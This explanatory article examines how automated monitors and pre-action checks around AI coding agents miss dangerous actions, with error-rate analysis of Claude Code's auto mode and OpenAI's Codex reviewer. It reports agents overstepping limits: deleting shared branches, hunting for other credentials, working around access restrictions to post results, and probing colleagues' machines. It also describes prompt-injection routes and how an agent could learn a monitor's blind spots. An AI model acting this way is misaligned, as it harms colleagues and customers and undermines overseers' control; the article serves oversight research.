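# The limits of automated detection and the role of human oversight in high-stakes AI agent deployments

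## What is an automated detector in an agent deployment, and what counts as a miss?

An AI agent is an AI model that acts through tools. It can run commands, send messages, edit files or change database records, and it usually takes many such steps towards a goal that a person has set. Programmers adopted agents early. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study by the AI company Anthropic, software engineering accounted for nearly half of the agent actions sampled from the company's customer traffic.

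Some of these actions can do damage, so companies place detectors around their agents. A detector is any automated system that labels what an agent reads, what it does, or the record of its work as safe or dangerous. Many detectors are themselves AI models, and they are taking over work from people. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, used to ask its user before running most commands. Anthropic's product documentation says that a second model now reviews actions by default in interactive sessions, but that this "does not guarantee safety". Both detectors and the people who approve actions or review flagged cases let some dangerous actions through.

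Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* includes an example, adapted from the company's incident log, in which a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches". A branch is a separate line of work in a software project. Some branches exist only on one person's computer, while others are on a server that colleagues share. The agent listed the branches on the server, built a search pattern to pick out the old ones, and issued a command to delete them. The user may have meant only the ones on their own computer.

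The full record of such a run, called its trajectory, consists of the user's instruction, the agent's reasoning, the command that listed the branches, the list it returned, the delete command and its result. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the trajectory from the outcome, which is the state of the world when the run ends. For example, a flight-booking agent can report that it has booked a flight when the airline's database has no reservation. Anyone who judges an agent by its trajectory alone will therefore miss any harm the trajectory doesn't show.

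### Where a detector can sit

One place for a detector is on what the agent reads, where it scans web pages, files and tool results for prompt injection, which means instructions hidden in content to redirect the agent. Popa (2026), in *AI Security Lecture 4*, part of a computer security course at Berkeley, describes a common design in which a smaller version of the agent's own model is instructed to look for such attacks. A detector in this position can stop an attack before the agent has done anything, but it may only issue a warning. The one in Claude Code passes the suspect content on with a warning and relies on the agent to heed it. This kind of detector would not have helped in the branch case, because the only instruction came from the user.

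A pre-action check sits later, between the agent's decision and its effect. It receives the delete command before the command runs and can block it, in which case the branches survive. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) lists what a check of this kind can ask about a proposed action:

- whether the agent has authority to use the tool
- whether the user intended the action
- whether the details of the command are well formed
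- whether sensitive details came from a trusted source
- whether the action breaks a policy

The difficulty in the branch case is determining what the user intended. Anthropic's reason for blocking is that the request was vague and the deletion irreversible.

A detector can have more than two possible verdicts. *DreamGuard* (2026), a research system, returns a verdict of pass, block, or hold. A hold interrupts the agent when the evidence is weak or when risk has built up over several steps.

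An after-the-fact monitor reads trajectories during or after a run and raises alerts. It cannot save branches that are already gone, but an alert may reach somebody while a colleague still has a copy, and the record helps to show what went wrong. Claude Code also has a detector in roughly this position. When an agent hands part of its task to a second agent, the detector reviews everything the second agent did, but only after that agent has finished and its actions have run. According to Anthropic's documentation, if the review finds a problem, the second agent's report still goes through with a security warning at the top.

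A detector that reviews actions after they run has the advantage of seeing the whole sequence. *DreamGuard* distinguishes immediate risks from "long-horizon" ones, where an action looks harmless at its own step but contributes to a hazardous result later. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports this problem with an internal model built to work alone for long periods. Its steps could each look acceptable while the sequence led to an outcome nobody would have approved. OpenAI paused access and added a monitor that follows the trajectory as it grows and can pause the session for the user to examine. A monitor that works during the run can thus still prevent the next step, though not the one just taken. *StepGuard* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) also blurs the boundary with pre-action checks by training a single detector both to audit finished trajectories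 and to check actions before they run.

A detector's position also limits its coverage, the share of agent activity that it checks. *guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and U, 2026) points out that a control can evaluate only the actions that cross the point where it sits. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes an example from OpenAI. Its programming agent Codex works inside a sandbox, a confined area of the computer, and must send a request to a separate reviewing agent before it acts outside. In the paper's illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 went to review. The sandbox limits the damage those 9,280 can do, but the reviewer doesn't check any of them, which is one reason Trębacz and colleagues want other monitoring alongside it.

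### Misses, false alarms and the threshold

A miss, or false negative, is a dangerous action that a detector or a person lets through. A false alarm, or false positive, is a harmless action that a detector flags or blocks. In an invented example, a pre-action check judges 1,020 actions, of which 20 are dangerous.

| | Check blocks it | Check allows it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous action | 16 | 4 (misses) | 20 |
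| Harmless action | 30 (false alarms) | 970 | 1,000 |

The miss rate is the share of dangerous actions that the check lets through, here 4 out of 20, or 20%. The false alarm rate is the share of harmless actions that it blocks, here 30 out of 1,000, or 3%. It is easy to divide the four misses by all 1,020 actions by mistake, which gives 0.4% and makes the detector seem much safer than it is.

Many sources report recall instead of the miss rate. Popa defines recall as attacks detected divided by attacks that occurred, which here is 16 out of 20, or 80%. Recall and the miss rate always add up to 100%. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, here 16 out of 46, or about 35%. Precision depends heavily on the base rate, which is the share of all actions that are dangerous.

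Neither error rate is a fixed property of the detector. Many detectors give each action a score, and the operator chooses a threshold above which the detector blocks. Suppose scores run from 0 to 100 and the table above shows the results for a threshold of 60. Other thresholds might give these results on the same actions:

| Block at a score of | Misses (of 20) | Miss rate | False alarms (of 1,000) | False alarm rate |
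|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 or more | 1 | 5% | 150 | 15% |
| 60 or more | 4 | 20% | 30 | 3% |
| 90 or more | 9 | 45% | 2 | 0.2% |

Moving the threshold from 60 down to 30 catches three more dangerous actions and blocks 120 more harmless ones. No threshold improves both columns, so to do that the operator needs a detector whose scores separate dangerous actions from harmless ones more cleanly. A detector built from a language model may have no numerical threshold, but its instructions can serve the same purpose. For example, the first stage of Claude Code's check is instructed to err on the side of blocking.

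A careful operator should not always choose the low threshold, because frequent interruptions can lead people to bypass the detector. OpenAI accepted somewhat lower recall when it deployed an automated code reviewer, reasoning that users bypass a slow or noisy system, and a bypassed detector catches nothing. False alarms also reduce how much work agents finish, though the protection can be worth the loss. When Zheng and colleagues tested their detector with agents on two test suites, successful attacks fell by 77.3% on average relative to unguarded agents, while the agents' score for useful work dropped by 2.8 points.

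The tables also depend on someone knowing which 20 actions were dangerous, which is often a matter of judgement. If the user in the branch case had written "delete the old branches on the server", the same command would have been ordinary work. Whether an action is dangerous in this sense depends on what the user authorised, so a tester cannot tell from the command alone. Testers also have to judge severity. When Trębacz and colleagues widened one of their tests to include destructive deletions and data tampering, their detector appeared to miss more. It had allowed most of those cases as not serious enough to stop, and the researchers often agreed. Whether such cases count as misses depends on how serious the tester decided an action must be before the detector should stop it.

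Whether a detector has missed a hazard also depends on when it raises the alert. *DreamGuard* marks the first step in a trajectory whose action would cause a concrete hazard, and aims to intervene at that step. An alert two steps later would be a failure for a pre-action check but a success for an after-the-fact monitor. Tests can also differ in whether they count actions or whole trajectories. One of the tests by Trębacz and colleagues counts a trajectory as caught if the detector would have rejected any action in it, which is an easier standard than catching the action that does the harm.

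A harmful action that the detector fails to flag should count as a miss even if, by luck, it does no damage. OpenAI replayed some of the situations in which its long-running model had misbehaved, this time with a new monitor in place, and judged everything the monitor missed to be of low severity. One of the missed actions was a command that would have killed every process the agent had permission to kill on that machine, but it timed out and did no damage.

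### Why an agent acts dangerously

Anthropic lists four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action. The branch deletion is an example of one of them, overeager behaviour, in which the agent is trying to help but goes beyond what the user authorised. In another example from the same log, an agent hit a login error in the middle of a task and, instead of asking for permission, started searching configuration files for other credentials that might work. Such behaviour is hard to catch because it contains no hostile reasoning and looks like ordinary problem-solving carried too far.

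In an honest mistake, by contrast, the agent has the facts wrong. It might mistake a shared resource for a test copy, or somebody else's branch for its own. In prompt injection, an attacker has planted instructions in a file, a web page or a tool's output. The last reason is misalignment, where the model pursues a goal of its own. When auto mode was new, Anthropic wrote that it did not see this in practice, though it tests every model it releases for misalignment.

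Blocking the action is the right response in all four cases, so a pre-action check does not need to identify the cause. The cause still affects which detectors might catch the action. Prompt injection leaves evidence in what the agent reads. An honest mistake may leave no evidence there or in the agent's reasoning, since the agent mistakes the branch for its own, and a detector can recognise the error only if it has information about who owns the branch. A misaligned model that hides its intentions may propose actions that each look harmless on their own. Anthropic tuned its own check towards overeager behaviour and honest mistakes because it had real examples of those.

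### What makes a deployment high-stakes

In a high-stakes deployment, an agent's action could cause serious harm that is hard to undo. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), separates the likelihood that something goes wrong from its impact, and treats reversibility as one factor in impact. An agent can move a meeting it put on the wrong day, but it cannot take back an email sent outside the company, and a contract or sale creates obligations that remain after any correction.

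The harm an agent can do also depends on its permissions. An agent that can only read a database cannot alter it, but one with wide permissions can do a lot of damage with a single command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an agent inside the company that tried to kill processes across roughly two thousand pods, the small units into which a computing cluster divides its work. It had also queued deletions that would have ended training jobs running on hundreds of processors. The detector flagged the commands before they ran. Harm on that scale usually reaches beyond the person who gave the instruction to colleagues, or to customers whose data the agent can access, who had no say in how much freedom the agent got.

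A miss rate counts every miss equally, regardless of how much harm it causes. In one study, Anthropic graded harm from 0 to 10. Overwriting a scratch file on the user's own machine scored 0, deleting rows from a live company database scored 7, and leaking a company's entire source code scored 10.

This is why an average error rate can mislead in a high-stakes deployment. In the earlier example of 20 dangerous actions, 19 might each cause an hour of repair work, while the last wipes a customer database and causes 10,000 hours. A detector that misses four of the minor actions allows 4 hours of damage, and one that misses three of them and the database wipe allows 10,003 hours, yet both have a miss rate of 20%. Expected damage is the chance of missing each dangerous action multiplied by the harm it would do, summed over all the actions. If every action has a 20% chance of being missed, the expected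 damage is about 2,004 hours, and 2,000 of them come from the database wipe. An operator who wants to reduce expected damage should therefore focus almost entirely on the chance of missing that action. If the data has no backup, later successes won't make up for the loss.

Irreversible actions are rare, so an average can obscure them. Anthropic sampled 998,481 agent actions from its customers' traffic and had its own model classify them. Only 0.8%, or about 8,000, appeared irreversible. Anthropic cautions that reassuring averages can hide the riskiest deployments.

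Dayos, a company that automates office work and appears as a case study in IMDA's framework, sorted its internal IT requests by stakes before assigning any to an agent. It scored each type of request on how bad an error would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent handles password resets and similar requests, about 60% of the total, with an audit every two weeks. For another 30%, the agent proposes a fix and an engineer has to approve it. The agent does not handle the remaining 10%, which includes security changes and updates to live systems.

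## Why do detectors miss dangerous actions?

Claude Code's auto mode, which checks an agent's actions before they run, is the best-documented system of its kind in commercial use. Anthropic has published how it evaluates actions, how often it erred in tests, and what most of the misses the company examined had in common. Some of the causes of those misses follow from Anthropic's deliberate choices.

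### How auto mode reaches a verdict

Most actions run without review by a separate model. The first tier allows tools that cannot change anything, such as those for reading and searching files, along with whatever the user has approved in advance. The second tier lets the agent write and edit files inside the project folder, because the user can inspect those edits later through version control, which keeps earlier versions of a project. The separate model reviews everything else, including shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system), web requests, calls to outside services and changes to files elsewhere on the machine.

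The second model works in two stages. In the first, it answers only yes or no on whether to block the action, under instructions that favour blocking. If the answer is no, the action runs. If the answer is yes, the model receives the same material again with a different final instruction, to reason through the case before deciding. Most actions clear the first stage, so Anthropic runs the slower reasoning only on the rest.

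Both stages apply the same written policy. It has more than twenty default block rules, which cover destroying or leaking data, weakening security, relying on things the agent has no basis to trust, and bypassing review or interfering with other people's work. It also has a short list of exceptions, such as installing software that the project already lists as a requirement. Under the policy, the model must judge a command by what it would do, not how it is worded.

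The detector that warns the agent about prompt injection in what it reads, which Anthropic calls a probe, runs separately from this check.

When the check blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to look for a safer route, so a false alarm usually leads to just one retry. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and asks the user to decide. In March 2026, a run with no user present ended at that point. According to Anthropic's current documentation, such a run now continues without the blocked action.

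Auto mode was opt-in until 14 August 2026, when Anthropic made it the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team subscriptions. In October it announced the same change for most of its other apps on those plans. Interactive sessions in a terminal or the VS Code editor now start in auto mode on every plan and through every cloud provider, except for organisations that use Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the US health privacy law. Those organisations still start in manual mode, as do scripted runs with no mode set. Administrators can also turn auto mode off. As a result of the new default, the check's misses can now affect people who never chose to use auto mode.

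### The cost of fewer false alarms

The results Anthropic published in March 2026 come from three sets of actions. The first is 10,000 real tool calls from its employees' sessions. The second is 52 real overeager actions that an employee refused or a later review flagged. The third is 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data to places it should not go.

| | False alarms, real traffic (10,000) | Misses, real overeager actions (52) | Misses, synthetic data leaks (1,000) |
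|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage receives only what the first has flagged. It can turn a block into a pass, but never a pass into a block, so it can only lower false alarms and only raise misses. The table shows how well it does this. If nearly all of the 10,000 real calls were harmless, the first stage blocked about 850 of them and the second released about 810, or 95%. For dangerous actions the relation is

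final miss rate = first-stage miss rate + (1 − first-stage miss rate) × r,

where r is the share of correct alarms that the second stage wrongly releases. Solving for r gives about 11% on the overeager actions and 4% on the data leaks. The second stage thus separates harmless from dangerous actions fairly well. Even so, about 60% of the final misses on overeager actions, and nearly 70% of those on data leaks, are actions that the first stage had caught.

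Anthropic accepted this because the first stage alone would interrupt users too often. At a false alarm rate of 8.5%, an agent doing nothing wrong would reach the limit of 20 blocks after about 235 reviewed actions. At 0.4%, it would take about 5,000. Users who are constantly interrupted might switch the checks off, and the same worry led OpenAI to accept lower recall in its code reviewer.

Whether 17% is tolerable depends on the alternative. Anthropic built auto mode for people who would otherwise let the agent run with no checks, and for them it is a large improvement. For someone who reads every command carefully before approving it, the company says the switch is "arguably a regression", and it warned in March that auto mode is "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review on ...". In Anthropic's later experiment, however, most people approving commands did far worse than auto mode's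 check.

These figures are for the March version. Anthropic has since changed the default model behind the check and the policy it applies, and later tests found different miss rates.

### Judging what the user agreed to

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check correctly identified the danger, such as a deletion or a change to shared infrastructure, but mistook something the user had said for permission.

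In one example, the user told the agent to "Clean up the PR". A PR, or pull request, is a set of proposed changes that colleagues review before they are added to the main project. The agent used a force-push, a command that overwrites the version on the shared server, though the user had said nothing about overwriting. Sometimes the user had approved a similar action earlier in the session, and the check treated that approval as covering the new action too.

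Anthropic does not say how many misses it examined, but a 17% miss rate on 52 actions is only about nine misses, so the pattern may rest on few cases. The pattern is still plausible because the policy was already strict about consent. It treated anything the agent chose on its own initiative as unauthorised until the user said otherwise, and it treated "can we fix this?" as a question, not an order. A stricter reading of consent would catch more overeager actions, but it would also block actions that users had asked for. Anthropic tried rewording the instructions and found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

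OpenAI's reviewing agent for Codex must also judge what the user wanted, because it approves risky actions that the user has explicitly requested. Trębacz and colleagues found that it stopped 90.3% of synthetic overeager actions and 99.3% of synthetic prompt injections. Anthropic's results also show more misses on overeager actions than on data leaks. One likely reason is that sending a password to an unknown server is wrong under almost any instruction, whereas deleting a branch is wrong only if the user wanted to keep it. The results also depend on the choice of test cases. In a wider test that included destructive deletions and data tampering, the share of injections stopped fell to 90.2%.

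Consent is even harder to trace when one agent delegates work to another. The first agent's instruction takes the place of the user's message, so everything in it looks authorised to a check that monitors the second agent. Auto mode therefore evaluates the instruction at delegation, while the record still shows that an agent wrote it.

Anthropic has since narrowed what counts as consent. Under the current documentation, a user has to name both the action and the detail that makes it dangerous, such as the branch that a force-push would overwrite. Writing only "you can force-push" does not lift the block. An approval also covers only one action unless the user makes it a standing one. By August 2026, Anthropic had also added a category of "hard denies" for leaking code and secrets, which the check should never approve. A user who wants such an action has to leave auto mode or run the command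 personally. The check no longer has to interpret consent for these actions, but it blocks some users who meant to allow them.

The check can also miss actions that a user has prohibited. If a user writes "don't push", the check treats the sentence as a reason to block but does not store it as a rule. It rereads the conversation at each action, so the sentence may be lost when Claude Code condenses a long conversation to fit the model's limits. According to Anthropic's configuration guide, an exception added by an individual developer can override an organisation's ordinary block rules. For a ban that must hold whatever anyone says, the company recommends a deny rule, which the permission system enforces before the check runs.

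### What the detector does not receive

Claude Code's check evaluates an action using the user's messages, the agent's commands, and the project's file of standing instructions. Claude Code withholds the agent's explanations and tool results from the check.

Anthropic removes the agent's explanations because an agent could use them to mislead the check, for instance by claiming that the user had already agreed. It removes the tool results because they can contain hostile text. Suppose a file contains an instruction to send the project's secret keys to a web address. The check doesn't receive the file, but it does receive the agent's command to send the keys, which the user never requested.

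The check did worse on overeager actions when Anthropic added the agent's messages and the tool results to the record. The company thinks that a shorter record is easier to read and gives the agent less opportunity to make its actions look good. The miss rate was lowest when Anthropic removed the user's messages as well, but the check then blocked things that users had plainly requested.

The drawback is that the check often cannot determine where a detail came from. Suppose a user says "cancel my job", and the agent issues a command to cancel job abc123. The command alone doesn't show whether the agent looked the number up or made it up, or whether the job belongs to a colleague. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, warned that the check might allow risky actions when it lacked context about the user's environment.

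Two of the changes that Anthropic had made by August 2026 supply some of this context. Before the agent sends code to a repository, the check now takes into account whether the destination is public, private or trusted, since the same transfer can be routine or a leak depending on where it goes. Before a command that could discard unsaved changes, Claude Code itself inspects the project and reports to the check whether any such changes exist. That report does not come from the agent or an attacker's text, so it avoids the risks that led Anthropic to withhold tool results from the check.

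Some facts will always be missing, so the policy has to specify what the check does without them. If the check cannot determine what a deletion command would delete, it blocks the command, which will cause some false alarms. If it cannot determine whether a repository is public, it does not block on that ground alone and applies its other rules, so it may miss some dangerous actions.

OpenAI made the opposite choice about tool results. According to *Auto-review*, OpenAI's documentation for the Codex reviewer, the reviewer receives the user's messages, the agent's visible updates, and the relevant tool calls with their outputs. It can also make read-only checks, though it rarely does. In the case of job abc123, it could see whether the number came from a real list of jobs. However, it is also exposed to any hostile text in the tool outputs. Trębacz and colleagues report that human and automated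 testers found ways to mislead the reviewer into approving commands, but they do not say whether the testers used tool outputs to do so. Their tests therefore do not show which design misses fewer dangerous actions.

Neither system receives the agent's private reasoning, so both could miss a harmful plan if the agent's commands look ordinary. A monitor that reads the reasoning might catch the plan if the reasoning reveals it. If a model conceals its reasoning, a block on the action itself can still stop it. Anthropic therefore regards the two kinds of monitoring as complementary.

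### Actions that never reach the detector

Auto mode's first two tiers allow actions without judging them, and users' own settings can let more through the same way. Anthropic found that, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written at least one rule that allows shell commands automatically. Many of these rules were broad enough to let almost any command run. Auto mode suspends the broad rules while it is on, because otherwise the check would never receive the commands that could do the most damage. Anthropic calls its list of such rules a best effort that will inevitably be incomplete.

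The check also has a gap in Code Mode, an optional feature in which the agent writes a short program that uses several tools. The check evaluates the program once, before it runs, but not the individual tool calls inside it.

Claude Code selects actions for review mainly by their type, while Codex selects them by whether they would leave the sandbox. Codex's reviewer handles requests to run a command outside the sandbox, use a blocked network connection, edit files outside the permitted folders, or open a website the agent has not visited before. In the illustrative snapshot from Trębacz and colleagues, the reviewer approved 713 of 720 such requests. After four of the seven refusals, the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user.

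A sandbox has an advantage over a model's judgement because the computer enforces it mechanically, whatever argument an agent makes. But it protects only what lies outside it. An agent can still ruin the files it has permission to edit, and Trębacz and colleagues warn that a model hiding its intentions might act inside the sandbox, where the reviewer would not notice. Users also weaken the boundary. The researchers found that a sizable minority of Codex users inside OpenAI had allowed every command that begins with "python", which permits nearly anything. OpenAI advises users to write narrow rules instead, because broad ones often remove the boundary the reviewer is meant to guard.

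### Steps that look acceptable one at a time

A check can assess every action with all the context it needs and still miss a harm that no single action causes. For example, an agent in a personnel office might export a table of staff numbers and names, then a week later export a table of staff numbers and salaries. Each export is routine, but anyone with both tables can work out what every colleague earns.

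OpenAI had this problem with an internal model built to work alone for very long periods. The model was capable enough to disprove the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry. Earlier models stopped and returned to the user when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying.

During one internal evaluation, the model was told to post its results only on Slack, the company's messaging service. Entrants to the public benchmark it was working on were supposed to submit results on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. After about an hour, the model got past the restrictions on outside access and published its results there. In another case, it noticed that other systems had already submitted successful but private solutions to its task, and it tried to obtain them. OpenAI uses this second case to illustrate the detection problem. The model had written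 openly, in its reasoning and in its comments to the user, that it was working around a control. Anyone reading the full trajectory could have found this evidence, but a detector that judged each command alone might have missed it.

OpenAI paused the model and turned the incidents into new tests. It found that its models became worse at remembering instructions over long runs, and trained this one to remember them better. It also gave users a clearer view of what the agent was doing and added its trajectory monitor. Such a monitor has to assess where the actions are leading as well as whether the latest action is allowed. If it raises a false alarm, the user can let the work continue.

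When OpenAI replayed a small set of past failures, the new safeguards caught considerably more than before but still missed some low-severity cases. In one of these, the model found that a machine it had been using was gone and began connecting to others. Without good reason, it tried and failed to enter machines that belonged to other employees.

The replay results are encouraging, but they cover only situations from failures that OpenAI already knew about and had designed the safeguards to address. The model also behaves differently from run to run, so a replayed session did not always repeat the original misconduct. Several weeks after restoring limited access, OpenAI had observed no serious circumvention, though it relies partly on the same monitoring to detect it.

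A detector that follows a whole trajectory has to read much more text, which may cause new errors. Anthropic's check, for example, did worse on overeager actions when it received a fuller record. Models may also be getting harder to monitor. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), a UK AI Security Institute study, found that many of the properties that let monitors catch a model's misconduct are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

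### Attackers who adapt

The 1,000 synthetic data leaks in Anthropic's test were a fixed set, whereas a real attacker can notice what gets blocked and try something else. If a check misses each attempt with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of k attempts gets through is 1 − (1 − p)^k. With the 5.7% miss rate from March, that is about 16% for three attempts and 69% for twenty. Real attempts are not independent. Repeating an identical command will mostly bring the same verdict, so the formula overestimates the success of an attacker who does that, but one who learns from each refusal may do better than it predicts.

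Limits on repeated blocks reduce the number of attempts an agent can make. Auto mode has limits of three and 20 for this purpose, and OpenAI's Codex ends the agent's current turn after three refusals in a row or ten in the last 50 reviews. Unattended Claude Code runs no longer have this cap on attempts, because the agent now keeps working after it reaches the limit.

Both products give the agent a reason when they refuse an action. This helps an honest agent find a safer method, and Trębacz and colleagues report that Codex does so after more than half of its refusals. The same reason could also help an agent that an attacker has taken over. In most sessions, Claude Code now gives the agent only the name of the rule it broke.

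A prompt injection attack on Claude Code must get past two detectors. First, the probe must miss the injected text, or the agent must ignore the warning. The text must then lead the agent to a command that the pre-action check, which does not receive the text, classifies as safe and consistent with what the user wanted. Anthropic considers this much harder than defeating either detector alone.

Defenders also adapt. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, gave Anthropic a set of attacks that had succeeded. Anthropic strengthened the check, which then missed fewer attacks in a retest but still missed some. Trębacz and colleagues are also fixing the weaknesses their testers found, but do not expect this kind of reviewer to ever provide firm guarantees. Agents can adapt without an attacker, too. OpenAI concluded from its long-running model that an agent that works effectively for long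 enough can learn an approval system's blind spots while pursuing its task.

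## What does a published miss rate say about a real deployment?

Published miss rates for Claude Code's auto mode range from zero to 81%. Some come from Anthropic, which also reported results from two outside testers, Apollo Research and Trajectory Labs. The highest come from academic researchers. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested the agent with deliberately vague requests in April, and *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with newer software in November.

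| Test | Dangerous actions | Share that got through |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, March 2026 | 52 real overeager actions | 17% |
| Anthropic, March 2026 | 1,000 synthetic data leaks | 5.7% |
| Anthropic's study of paid testers | 1,053 clearly dangerous commands | 11% |
| Apollo, before Anthropic strengthened the check | Synthetic attacks, number not published | 12% |
| Apollo, afterwards | Synthetic attacks, number not published | 7% |
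| Trajectory Labs | 720 prompt injection attempts | 0% |
| Ji and colleagues, all actions | 142 actions beyond what the user authorised | 81% |
| Ji and colleagues, actions the check received | 91 of those 142 | 70.3% |
| Yang and colleagues | 24 actions beyond what the user authorised | 54% |

Anthropic changed the product between some of these tests, but that explains little of the spread in miss rates. A miss rate is always measured on a particular set of dangerous actions, and these sets differ greatly in difficulty. The tests also differ in what counts as a miss.

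### Attacks from outside testers

Apollo inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions during a two-week pilot. After Anthropic strengthened the check against the attacks that succeeded, Apollo tested the new version on other attacks that Anthropic had never had access to. The new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Across these two groups, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

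The improvement is probably real. The hidden attacks are the strongest evidence for it, because Anthropic could not have tuned the check to them. The 7% miss rate is harder to apply elsewhere, because Apollo built its attacks to find weaknesses. Anthropic itself warns that the figure "should not be taken as the miss rate on real traffic". Ordinary traffic isn't necessarily easier, since the check had missed 17% of real overeager actions in March. Anthropic also doesn't give the number of attacks, so outsiders can't calculate the margin of error.

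Trajectory Labs counted how many attacks succeeded, not how many the detector missed. An injection succeeded only if the agent followed it and no safeguard stopped the resulting action. The company ran 72 scenarios ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode.

However, a much weaker check could also have scored zero, because almost no attacks succeeded even without one. With auto mode off and no additional safeguards, attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded 0.09% of the time on average. If that average covers the same three models, it amounts to about two successes in 2,160 attempts.

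A detector's effect is easier to see in the results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with Codex's reviewer on, so the reviewer cut successful attacks by about 69%. Claude's safeguards made a more visible difference in a test of browser agents reported by The Decoder, a technology news site, where attacks on Claude Opus 5 succeeded 3.7% of the time without auto mode's two layers and never with them.

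The conditions of the Trajectory Labs evaluation, which Anthropic commissioned, limit the comparison between companies. Trajectory Labs had optimised the attacks against Claude Opus 4.7, an older model, rather than against the models in the results. It also used its own browser connection, which lacked the protections that Anthropic and OpenAI build into their browser extensions. OpenAI had released a newer version of its reviewer by the time Anthropic published the figures.

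### Vague requests

Ji and colleagues wrote 128 requests for four kinds of routine maintenance: deleting old branches, cancelling computing jobs, restarting unhealthy services and deleting stored files. The requests varied in how direct they were, how many items they could cover, and whether they concerned a low-impact or high-impact part of the system. One request was to "cancel my stale job for ticket 4812". The simulated system also contained similar jobs that the agent was supposed to leave alone.

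An answer key listed what the agent was allowed to change for each request. The researchers ran the requests through Claude Code and extracted 253 actions that changed something. They counted an action as unsafe if any of its targets was not in the key. Another Claude model labelled the actions, and a person independently checked 50 of the labels and agreed with 44.

The researchers found that reversing the six disputed labels would lower the 81% only to 79.6%. This test is lenient, because about 30 labels would be disputed if the same rate of disagreement held across all 253 actions. But the disagreements concerned edits with no clear target or with a permitted one, so the count of actions on forbidden targets is probably more reliable than the overall agreement suggests.

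Auto mode let 115 of the 142 unsafe actions through. Of these, 51 never reached the check because they were edits to files inside the project folder, which auto mode allows without review. The simulated system's lists of jobs and stored files were in that folder, so an agent that could not find the usual command sometimes edited the list instead. A company that keeps its job list in a separate service would not have this problem, but one that manages its servers through project files might.

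The check itself received 91 unsafe actions and allowed 64 of them, or 70.3%. It also blocked 31.9% of the safe actions it received. Tasks that involved deleting stored files accounted for 78 of the 115 misses overall. Without those tasks, the overall miss rate would have been 37 out of 58, or about 64%.

Even 64% is far above Anthropic's 17%, but Ji and colleagues deliberately chose hard cases, with permitted and forbidden targets side by side. They tested one agent model in a simulated environment, with one run per request, and they warn against applying the results to ordinary traffic.

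Yang and colleagues gave the same 128 requests to newer versions of three programming agents. Claude Code's check missed 13 of 24 out-of-scope actions, Codex's missed 78 of 84, and the check in Alibaba's Qwen Code missed 28 of 35. They found that 132 of these 143 out-of-scope actions broke rules in the answer key that appeared in neither the user's request nor the tool results. In one case, the user asked the agent to delete old files for a range of tickets without saying whose files, but the answer key allowed deleting only the user's own.

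This finding changes how to interpret the 81% figure. Ji and colleagues say they made their answer key by mechanically applying the limits in each request, but the later study suggests that much of the key relied on rules that weren't in the requests. A check that received only the request had no access to those rules. It could have blocked whenever the scope was unclear, but that would have caused more false alarms.

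Yang and colleagues next added a sentence to each request stating the permitted environment, the owner and usually the software component, and resubmitted the same recorded actions.

| Check | Miss rate, original request | Miss rate, scope stated | False alarm rate, original request | False alarm rate, scope stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
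| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

In earlier tests in this series, neither a stronger model nor more information about the targets reliably reduced misses. Adding sentences that stated the agent's scope reduced both misses and false alarms, which changing the detector's threshold cannot do. Those sentences came from the answer key, so they were more complete than most users' instructions would be. Still, an operator who writes down which systems and whose files an agent may touch can expect fewer misses from the same detector.

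The original misses are more than artefacts of the answer key. If an agent deletes a colleague's files, the colleague has lost them whether or not the user mentioned who owned them. The 81% figure is a poor estimate of how well the check applies rules it has been given, but it is useful evidence of what happens when users leave the rules out.

The study also shows why a miss rate means little without the false alarm rate. On the original requests, Claude Code's check blocked 46% of the out-of-scope actions and 37% of the authorised ones, a difference that could be due to chance. A check that blocked 46% of all actions at random would have the same miss rate. When the researchers substituted a stronger model, Claude Opus 5.5, misses fell to 1 in 24. But the model refused to answer every request that reached the second stage, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. On 224 authorised actions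 from a separate set of tasks, false alarms rose from 23 to 134.

A miss rate also doesn't measure how often the agent attempts something dangerous. The checks in Codex and Qwen Code missed fairly similar shares of out-of-scope actions, 93% and 80%. Yet 54 of Codex's 128 tasks ended with unauthorised changes, compared with 24 of Qwen Code's, largely because the agent in Codex proposed more out-of-scope actions.

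### Rare dangers and false alarms

To predict how a detector will perform in a deployment, an operator also needs the base rate, which is the share of actions that are dangerous. Suppose a company's agents take 1,000,000 actions, of which 100 (1 in 10,000) are dangerous, and a detector with the error rates Anthropic published in March reviews them all. At a miss rate of 17%, the detector catches 83 dangerous actions and misses 17. It also blocks 0.4% of the 999,900 harmless actions, or about 4,000. Only about 2% of its alerts (83 of roughly 4,083) are therefore real.

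For a base rate b, a miss rate m and a false alarm rate f, the share of alerts that are real is

b(1 − m) / [b(1 − m) + (1 − b)f].

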